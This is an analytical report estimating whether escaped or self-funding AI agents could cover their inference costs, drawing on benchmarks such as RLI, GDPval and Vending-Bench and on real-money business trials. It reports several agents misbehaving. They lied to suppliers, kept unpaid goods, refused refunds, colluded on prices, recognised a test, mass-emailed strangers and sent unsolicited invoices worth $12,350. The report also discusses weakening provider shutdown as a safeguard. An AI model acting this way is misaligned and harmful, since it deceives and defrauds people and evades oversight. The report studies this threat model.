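These results are very sensitive to k and to the time horizon. Across the range of k for leading models, the chance of success in ten attempts runs from 28% at k = 0.9 to 76% at k = 0.6. The horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he handled errors in the human completion times, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that large in the 27-hour horizon would put the chance of success in ten attempts anywhere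 from 13% to 95%.

The 61% also assumes that attempts are independent. Zhao notes that in METR's data, the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If the same is true of start-up plans, an agent that has failed five times is probably attempting something it can't do. The 61% is therefore an upper bound for these inputs. In the extreme case, where each plan either always works or never does, ten attempts are no better than one and the chance stays at 9%. An agent could improve its odds by trying a different kind of business each time.

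The agent also has to pay for these attempts before it has any income. At the post's prices, one attempt costs $2,816, so an agent that escaped with $3,000 could afford only one. At $3.60 per human-equivalent hour, it could afford five.

Treating the plan as a single 160-hour task may be too pessimistic. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, and much of setting up a business consists of separate chores, such as building a website or opening a payment account. The post argues that splitting a plan among several agents makes things worse, because every piece has to succeed. With ten 16-hour pieces and a 27-hour horizon, each piece succeeds 62% of the time, and all ten succeed on the first try less than 1% of the time. But if the agent can tell which pieces have failed and redo only those, it needs about 1.6 attempts per piece, and the whole plan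 costs about $4,600 instead of $31,300. The post finds a similar saving for an 80-hour job that a person checks every ten hours.

The post's argument against splitting also depends on agents becoming more reliable as they get further into a task, so that a fresh agent starts at a disadvantage. Zhao shows that a k below 1 is not evidence of this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the agent's successes on long tasks come mainly from the easy ones, the overall curve flattens even when the hazard is constant within each task. In Zhao's four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. If that holds for real work, splitting tasks into shorter pieces would help.

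The estimate's greatest weakness is that it applies a horizon measured mostly on software tasks to running a business. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while finding clients depends on other people and has no automatic score. Results from ordinary office work are also less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on agents inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

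OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours on that work. That may be an underestimate if some of the tasks were impossible. With a three-hour horizon and k = 0.7, an agent that couldn't split a 160-hour plan would complete it about once in 74,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that longer jobs are harder, as they are among METR's tasks. That may not be true of paid work, since agents' success on freelance projects does not fall with length.

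## Benchmarks built from paid freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that people have completed, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Nearly every project has a price, so the RLI's results come closer than those of most benchmarks to showing what an agent could earn.

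For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and kept the projects that somebody else could redo from the files alone. Each project consists of a brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company, and another for a 3D model of an engagement ring.

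The projects took people more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991 in total. The average project took 29 hours and paid $633, but half paid $200 or less, because a few very large jobs raise the average. The averages work out at about $22 an hour, far below the $120 to $150 an hour that Ord and *On economics of ASI agents* assumed for a human worker. At that post's running cost of $17.60 per human-equivalent hour, even an agent that never failed would keep only about $4 an hour. At the $3.60 implied by the reply to Ord, it would keep about $18.

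Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In the 2025 tests, evaluators agreed 94% of the time and took about 11 minutes per judgment, since most failures were obvious, such as videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

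### Scores since October 2025

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. These models all have newer successors, so today's best agents can probably do better.

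The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Fable 5's score as 15.80%. Some reports give 16.1%, which the center first published in its newsletter, *AISN #76*. Evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects by then, because the US government had restricted access to the model (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*).

Some of the rise came from changes in how the agents were run. The first agents typically had an hour per project and could spend up to $30. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics chip when they needed one and a higher spending cap. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. But extra time and software don't seem to account for most of the improvement. *What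 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the developers extended the time limit and installed more programs.

### Would the work have paid for itself?

Dividing $143,991 by 240 gives $600 per project. The $633 average leaves out the 5% of projects with no recorded price. At 15.8%, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt.

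That assumes the jobs an agent completes are worth as much, on average, as the ones it fails. In the 2025 tests, the completed jobs were worth much less. Manus completed six jobs worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287. The six agents in the main results completed 25 jobs in total, worth an average of $231. The table shows expected income under both assumptions, before any marketplace fee.

| Model | Success rate | Income per attempt, $600 a success | Income per attempt, $231 a success | Spending cap |
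|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $36 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $19 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $14 | $50 |

The low value of the 2025 successes may have been partly luck. Most projects pay far less than the average, so a handful of successes will usually pay little on average. The 2026 successes may be worth closer to $600 each, because agents no longer seem to do worse on long projects, which tend to pay more.

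If every attempt reached the spending cap, Opus 4.8 would just break even at $600 a success, and the other two would lose money. But the center chose caps that most projects would not reach. It didn't publish the average spending this time; in 2025 the average was $2.34, with a $30 cap. Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, covers professional tasks in 55 occupations. Fable 5 cost $15.70 per task on it and GPT-5.5 cost $3.80, according to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. At those costs, both models would make a profit on RLI projects under either assumption about income.

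Those costs may be too low for RLI, where agents kept revising until the reviewer approved. But an average coding turn costs about half as much at Fable 5.2's rates, so a run that used the full $150 on Fable 5 might now cost about $75 if it took the same number of tokens.

Even the 2025 agents might have covered their inference costs. Manus earned $1,720 over 240 attempts, or $7.17 per attempt, about three times the average cost of $2.34. An agent that fails 39 times out of 40 can still make a profit if each attempt costs a couple of dollars and someone keeps giving it work.

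A small budget makes the cost per attempt even more important. With $3,000, an agent that spent $150 per attempt could try 20 projects and complete about three, earning $600 at the median price of $200. If it spent $15.70 per attempt, it could try about 190 projects and complete about 30, earning roughly $7,000 even at the lower 2025 average.

### Long projects were no harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they took a professional, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The time-horizon models in the previous section assume the opposite, that agents fail more often on longer jobs. Agents needed only minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

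If this holds, a self-funding agent should look for large jobs. Price and completion time are closely correlated in RLI, and at the same chance of success, a $2,000 project would bring in ten times as much per attempt, on average, as a $200 one. Inference would probably cost more too, but not necessarily ten times more. The evidence is thin because Fable 5 had only about 38 successes, which leaves few in each length group.

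The type of work seems to matter more than its length. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents' successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Agents did badly at architecture, games and other work that they had to inspect visually. An agent that took only the kinds of job it was good at could therefore score much higher than it does across all jobs.

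RLI probably understates how well such a specialist could do, because its developers excluded content writing on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects. But clients can also use a chatbot for that work themselves, and they now buy less of it. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on freelance marketplaces, cites figures from the data firm Vollna showing that Upwork postings for writing fell 32% in 2025 and translation postings fell 20%.

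### An agent can't easily tell which work is good

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until it matched the human success rate of 3.3% on four older models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

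| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it approved two to three times as much work as people did. In one project GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking around, and agents are still poor at using that kind of software.

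A self-funding agent that checked its own work would have the same problem. Even if the judge had approved every good GPT-5.5 project, only 35% of the projects it approved would have been good. It rejected at least 80% of the bad projects, much more than the 45% that *On economics of ASI agents* assumed for an AI verifier. But more than 90% of the projects were bad, so the bad ones it approved still outnumbered the good ones.

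The judge's check would still be useful. If GPT-5.5 delivered everything, it would send out 15 bad projects for every good one. Delivering only the projects the judge approved could reduce that to about two. But the agent would then have nothing to deliver on more than 80% of the jobs it had accepted, and it would have to try again or let those clients down.

Hiring a person to check an agent's work might cost less than the post assumed. The post's allowance for review would be nearly six hours for the average RLI project, but the RLI evaluators took 11 minutes. The evaluators could compare the work with a professional's version, however, which an agent's reviewer would not have, and reviews will take longer as the mistakes become less obvious.

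### Other tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of office work. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks, which represent 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professional's work on 74% of them, according to Brand and Burnham, while the best RLI score was about 4%. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which suit language models much better than animation and 3D design do.

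APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests agents on investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take an expert only two hours on average, but the best score in February was 30%. Mercor designed the tasks to be hard for AI, and they come with folders full of irrelevant files. The low score on such short tasks suggests that the time a person needs is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

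An attempt often costs a trivial amount compared with a professional's pay. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports average costs per task on Artificial Analysis' index of nine tests, which includes its own version of GDPval. At low effort, a task cost $0.18 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.77 with Fable 5.1. By comparison, seven hours of work at RLI's $22 an hour would cost $154. Harder tasks cost more. On Agents' Last Exam, counting failed attempts, each success cost about $16 with GPT-5.5, which passed 24% of tasks, and about $71 with Fable 5, which passed 22%.

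A high GDPval score is weaker evidence of earning power than the same score on RLI, because experts invented GDPval's tasks and no client ordered them. Both benchmarks give the agent everything it needs at the start and grade whatever it hands in. Brand and Burnham point out that real work usually involves a long exchange in which people settle what they want, add requirements and comment on drafts. They conclude that progress on these tests indicates better assistants for isolated tasks, not replacements for whole jobs. Their objection applies less to freelance projects, which usually come with less background than work inside a company.

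Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work is more realistic, because models have to find the background information themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Work of that quality could save an employee a lot of time, but a freelance client who ordered a finished report may pay nothing for one that meets only about two-thirds of the criteria.

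### Winning the job and getting paid

Every RLI attempt starts with a job that someone else has already won. The freelancers who supplied the projects had verified Upwork accounts and an average of 89 earlier jobs completed there. A new agent would have no track record and have to bid against people like them.

Bidding costs money too. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent spends $1 on each proposal and wins one job in 40. It would then spend an average of $40 on proposals for each job it wins, which is most of Opus 4.8's expected $50. It would also have to find 40 suitable postings for each win.

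A track record may matter slightly less than it used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 2.3 million contracts on Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired in the categories most exposed to language models, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. This would help an unknown agent that charged very little. It also means the agent may not be able to charge RLI prices, most of which clients paid within the past five years.

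The market for small jobs is shrinking as well. According to Huxiu, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less. Most RLI projects are in that range. Entry-level postings fell 29% in the first half of the year, compared with 19% for all postings. Demand for projects that involve AI is growing, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that these have larger budgets. But Huxiu reports that clients ask for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT jobs on Upwork.

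Revisions could turn some of an agent's failed projects into sales, though each round would add to its inference costs. Agents tested on RLI in 2025 were instructed not to ask questions, and a project failed if the first delivery was unacceptable. About 36% of that year's deliveries were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. A real client might ask for the missing part or a file that opens.

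At Fable 5's success rate, an agent that delivered all its work would disappoint more than five clients for every one it satisfied. The disappointed clients could ask for refunds and leave bad reviews that would make the next job harder to win.

Finally, the agent has to pay for inference right away, while the client pays later or not at all. If it made ten attempts a week that cost $50 each and waited two weeks for payment, it would need $1,000 in reserve, even if its income covered its costs on average. A human freelancer mainly spends their own time, so they don't have to pay anyone for their hours of work while they wait for a late payment.

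## Model comparisons: the cheapest model that could pay its way

The best model for a self-funding agent depends on the job. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 cost four times as much per task as GPT-5.5 and passed slightly fewer tasks, but on RLI it completed two and a half times as many projects.

Suppose a model succeeds on a share P of its attempts, each attempt costs c, and the agent keeps v from each sale. A failed job also costs the agent L, in refunds or lost future work. The expected profit per attempt is

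Pv − c − (1 − P)L = P(v + L) − c − L

The final L is the same for every model, so the agent should choose the model with the highest P(v + L) − c. A better model is worth paying for if the extra chance of success, multiplied by v + L, is more than the extra cost. The table shows the profit per attempt for three invented models.

| Job | Cheap model (60% success, $0.10) | Middling model (80%, $1) | Leading model (90%, $8) |
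|---|---|---|---|
| $3 sale | $1.70 | $1.40 | −$5.30 |
| $30 sale | $17.90 | $23.00 | $19.00 |
| $300 sale | $179.90 | $239.00 | $262.00 |
| $30 sale, each failure costs $60 | −$6.10 | $11.00 | $13.00 |

In the last row, the cheap model finishes most of its jobs and still loses money.

Actual costs per task differ by about as much as these. *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (虎嗅网, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Rhodium: a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 with the top tier of Claude. If Claude raised the success rate by ten percentage points, it would be worth the extra money when v + L exceeded roughly $15 to $40. The median RLI project paid $200, so an agent doing that kind of work should usually pay for the better model.

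Specialist work costs more per attempt. On GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, Gemini 4 Carbon costs a little over $16 per task, according to HelenTech's *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores 10.9%. Each success therefore costs about $147. A chip designer might gladly pay that, but Kan and colleagues also say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

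### A simulated vending machine

If a model is too weak for a job, P is close to zero and the agent loses c on nearly every attempt, so a lower price only slows the losses. Researchers can give many models the same money-making task to find out how capable a model must be to cover its costs.

The best-known test of this kind comes from Andon Labs, a company that has agents run small businesses, simulated and real. Its original *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each task was very simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late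 or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

Successive Grok models show that income can appear quickly once a model is good enough. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with. Grok 4.5 finished with $3,887, Grok 4.6 with $9,047 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537.

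Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in mid-November, $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so the best model made about a quarter of that.

Andon has also published the cost of a year of model calls for three of the models. The last column shows the final balance minus that cost and the $500 of starting money.

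| Model | Final balance | Inference bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

These profits may be slightly too low. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agents' instructions set a price of $100 per million output tokens, so the balances may already include a charge for tokens. Caching would also lower the bills, which Andon calculates without it.

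Astra's profit is $381 higher than Sol's, but its balance varied by ±$1,074 over five runs, so the two are effectively tied. An agent with little cash should choose Sol. If the machine had half as many customers, Astra's extra income would fall to about $540, less than the extra $706 it spends on inference.

The inference bills are low partly because the simulation compresses each day into about 8 to 16 messages, or 3,000 to 6,000 per run. Sol's bill comes to 28 cents per simulated day. The agents in the real-world Bottleneck Labs trial used about $133 of inference a day. At that rate, a year would cost almost $49,000, three times the best balance on the leaderboard.

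A simulation may also understate or overstate what a model could earn. Fable 5.2 has the top score on Artificial Analysis' general index but came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that the model recognised the test, recalled details of the paper describing it and suspected that complaints and supplier failures were part of the exam. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result. Cheating may have inflated other models' profits. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 refused refunds. Real suppliers and customers could refuse to deal with such a business again.

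In trials with real money, even the leading models still seem to earn less than they cost to run. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial earned nothing, whichever model they ran. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents had to think up and run real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. The model that came first made no sales but lost the least.

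### Profit per dollar of inference

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models a larger vending business with 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan in cash. The agents ran the business for 180 simulated days, with customer demand based on real sales records. Each restocking visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The table shows averages over three runs. The inference bills are approximate, worked out from the other two columns.

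| Model | Gain in net assets (yuan) | Inference bill | Gain per dollar of inference (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 269,000 | $240 | 1,117 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 108,000 | $15 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94,000 | $3 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63,000 | $19 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 52,000 | $27 | 1,920 |
| Rule-based program | 171,000 | none | – |

GPT would be a better choice for an agent than DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek made by far the most per dollar of inference. At about seven yuan to the dollar, GPT's inference would cost roughly 1,700 yuan more than DeepSeek's, but GPT made 175,000 yuan more. Gain per dollar would matter if the agent could open another business for each $3 it saved, but each business also needs 20 machines and 40,000 yuan, which are much harder to get than tokens.

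All 15 runs made money, though some models were much less consistent than others. The standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was 46% of their average, compared with about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Four of the five models did worse than the rule-based program, which used standard inventory formulas and no language model. A self-funding agent could also run such a program, but any other vending operator could do the same at almost no cost.

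### How far open-weight models trail

An agent that can't keep an account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has to use an open-weight model. Many cloud companies host these models and sell access by the token, so the agent may not need to rent its own chips. According to 虎嗅网, these companies usually don't owe the model's developer a licence fee.

The size of the gap depends on the test:

- On Vending-Bench 2, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged $8,314, a little over half of GPT-6 Astra's balance. Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models, most of which are open, trail Western ones by about 111 days. They are improving faster and would catch up in October 2027 if both trends continued.
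- On an October index of finance, software and other work tasks, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 55%, the highest of any Chinese model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 69%.
- On Artificial Analysis' general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra in October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its developer, Moonshot, promised to release the weights on November 4.

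The Kimi result suggests a very small gap, but it may be weak evidence about earnings. Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, made the least money in AutoVend, and Fable 5.2 led the general index but was mediocre at running a shop.

A lag of 111 days is about as long as METR's time horizons take to double. If the same lag applied to METR's tasks, an open-weight model would have half the horizon of the leading closed one. On a job as long as the closed model's horizon, the open-weight model would succeed about 32% of the time instead of 50%, using the Weibull curve with k = 0.7. It would need about three attempts per finished job instead of two. Cheaper tokens could easily offset the cost of the extra attempts, but customers would see more failed deliveries.

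The lag also affects how easily anyone could stop such an agent. In early 2026, open models did badly on long tasks, so a few closed providers could have disabled most capable agents by closing their accounts. GLM-5.2's results make that safeguard less dependable.

### Using two models

An agent can also use a cheap model for routine steps and a strong one for hard steps, which engineers call routing. Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, pays about $700 a month for AI, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026). He spends $500 of that on Claude and ChatGPT for planning and review, and $200 on Chinese models that do about 90% of the tasks. The coding company Cursor estimated that building a web browser would cost a little over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 if Anthropic's Opus 4.8 shared the job with Cursor's own, cheaper model, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI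 and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor has an interest in that comparison because it sells the cheaper model.

Some firms have found that they hardly need the strong model. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on model calls than on salaries, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). In June it switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which cut its inference costs by about 95% without changing its success rate. Since Claude was no more likely to succeed, no job was valuable enough to justify its higher price.

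When the cheap model makes more mistakes, routing can cost more than it saves. Suppose a job has 100 steps, ten of them hard, and the strong model costs $0.20 a step while the cheap one costs $0.01. Using the strong model throughout would cost $20, while using it only for the hard steps would cost $2.90. If the strong model would finish the job half the time, and the cheap model adds a 0.1% risk of ruining it at each of the 90 routine steps, routing lowers the chance of success from 50% to about 46%. On a $200 job, the agent saves $17.10 and loses about $9 of expected income. If the job pays more than about $400, the expected loss is greater than the saving, and the agent should use the strong model throughout.

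Switching between models costs extra, because one model can't use another's cache and has to read the whole record at full price. An agent should give each whole subtask to one model where it can, or pass on a short summary.

An agent can also try the cheap model first and call the strong one only after a failure. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) recommends this for Fable 5.2, which averaged 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' index. With the 60% and 90% models from the first table, the average cost per job would fall from $8 to $3.30. But the agent has to notice the failures, and the AI judge used on RLI was too lenient.

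An agent without access to closed models can route tasks only among open ones. If an agent runs short of money and switches entirely to a cheaper model, it risks dropping below the threshold, where it would earn nothing and couldn't afford to switch back.

### Niches too poor for a large model

*Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist only of text files and rent whatever model they can get. One view is that agents carrying their own model will usually do better once that becomes practical, because they are much harder to shut down. Text-only agents would still have an advantage in niches where income is too low to support a large model.

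DeepSeek's inference in AutoVend cost less than two cents per simulated day. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, one chip costs $48 a day and a 13-chip server costs $624. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, would need about 75 chips, or $3,600 a day. A niche worth $5 a day could support an agent that buys a few tokens at a time, but not one that rents even a single chip.

Such a niche might also be fairly safe from competition, because few people would start a business to earn $5 a day. But a text-only agent depends on a host that will sell it tokens, and it still has to find the niche. The agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial spent $133 a day looking for customers. At that rate, one day of searching would use up almost four weeks of income from a niche that brings in $5 a day.

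### Competitors can buy the better model

Even if a cheap model can do a job, a customer may prefer a seller with a better one. Suppose a good result is worth $30 to the customer, who pays in advance and gets nothing from a bad one. With the cheap model from the first table, the work is worth 60% of $30, or $18, and costs the agent $0.10. If the agent sold it at cost, the customer's expected gain would be $17.90. A seller with the middling model could charge $6, give the customer an expected gain of $18 and keep $5. The agent would lose the sale because it could match that offer only by selling below cost.

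The seller whose model has the highest Pv − c can make the best offer, where v is now the value of the result to the customer. For a $3 job, the cheap model still has the highest Pv − c. The objection therefore holds for valuable jobs, but not for jobs so small that a better model adds more cost than value.

Customers may also split their business among several sellers. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with an average balance of $10,530, but the other two still finished with about $8,000 each. Sol made 27% less than it did alone, Grok 25% less and Opus 12% less. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

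An agent limited to open-weight models would be at a disadvantage for most jobs. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compared models' general ability with their cost per task and found that in late October an open model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets, down from 41% in June. Those open models were all in the cheaper half of the price range, so at higher budgets a competitor with access to closed models could buy a better model for the same money.

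## Trials in which agents ran businesses with real money

Since 2025, Anthropic, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have let agents run businesses with real money. These agents have to attract customers, whereas in Vending-Bench 2 customers arrive throughout the simulated year. None of these trials has yet shown an agent whose income covered all its running costs, including inference.

### Project Vend

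In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over the chat service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

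The shop lost money even though customers were keen to buy. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. Its worst loss came from selling a large order of metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up.

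Results improved after Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, one of the most effective changes. Adding another agent as chief executive helped less. It cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which brought in no revenue. By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

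People still did much of the work. The agent had no way to pay for anything, so a human checked every purchase. Staff delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when a deal was going wrong. In one case, the agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids.

A profitable week at the shop may not have covered the cost of running the model, which neither of Anthropic's reports gives. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales from seven vending machines at a little over $14,000. If half of that was profit on the goods, each machine had made about $1,000 on average, enough for about a week of inference at $133 a day, the rate in the later Bottleneck Labs trial. A vending machine probably needs much less inference than that, but sales this small leave little money for it.

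Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year of running the machine at Anthropic, he didn't think humans could do much better. But a human manager might not make enough from one office vending machine to live on either. Anthropic's employees had also largely tired of trying to trick the agent by the end of 2025. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar agent in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, people quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

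### An app business that gained five users

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July 2026 test of whether an agent could expand an existing business. The lab gave the model GutCheck, a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent had 24 hours, $350, an email address and full control of a Mac mini.

The app gained five users and no new revenue. The agent found several parts of the app to improve but decided marketing was a better use of its time. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, and login errors kept it from setting up adverts with Apple and Meta. A bot check also blocked it from a forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, though the forum's founder agreed to post about the app for it. The agent emailed people who had tried test versions of the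 app and paid $99.50 for 50 testers, whom it encouraged to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free.

Some of the trouble came from the lab's set-up. The bank's system for issuing payment cards was broken, and the lab had not noticed beforehand. The web browser also used up all the computer's memory, and the agent lost three hours to the resulting crash.

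The lab's figure of $447 for the total loss implies an inference bill of roughly $350, or about $14 an hour. That would be about $1.08 per million tokens the agent read, so most of the text probably came from the cache. Even at that low rate, the agent spent $89 per new user.

### Seven agents and 11 visitors

In its second trial, published in September 2026, Bottleneck Labs had seven agents start businesses from scratch and told them to make as much money as they could. Each had 72 hours, $300, a Mac mini, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe.

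The agents quickly came up with things to sell. One running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked the quality of public software projects. Another, running Grok 4.5, offered to rewrite people's CVs, and one running GPT 5.6 Sol offered to fix a company's web page within 48 hours. But the agents' paid adverts appeared only 76 times in total, and their sites had only 11 genuine visitors. Even a site that sells to one visitor in 50 has an 80% chance of selling nothing to 11 people, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the products were any good.

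Several agents tried email instead, and together they sent 2,797 messages. The Grok agent collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a technology forum, where one job seeker complained of getting about three emails a day. The Qwen agent reached the sending limits of its email service and paid for another, but that account was soon temporarily blocked. It then turned to Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a seller issues an invoice. It sent strangers 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total, for audits they hadn't ordered. The Grok agent sent invoices for another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

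The emails led to no sales, and inference for the whole trial cost about $1 per email sent. If one recipient in 1,000 had bought something, each sale would have needed to bring in $1,000 just to cover the inference.

Almost every agent also spent most of its time with its own loop paused, and one running the model Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row. The agents still ran up large inference bills. Pausing is sensible for an agent that pays by the token and has nothing to do but wait for replies, but these agents had very few replies to wait for.

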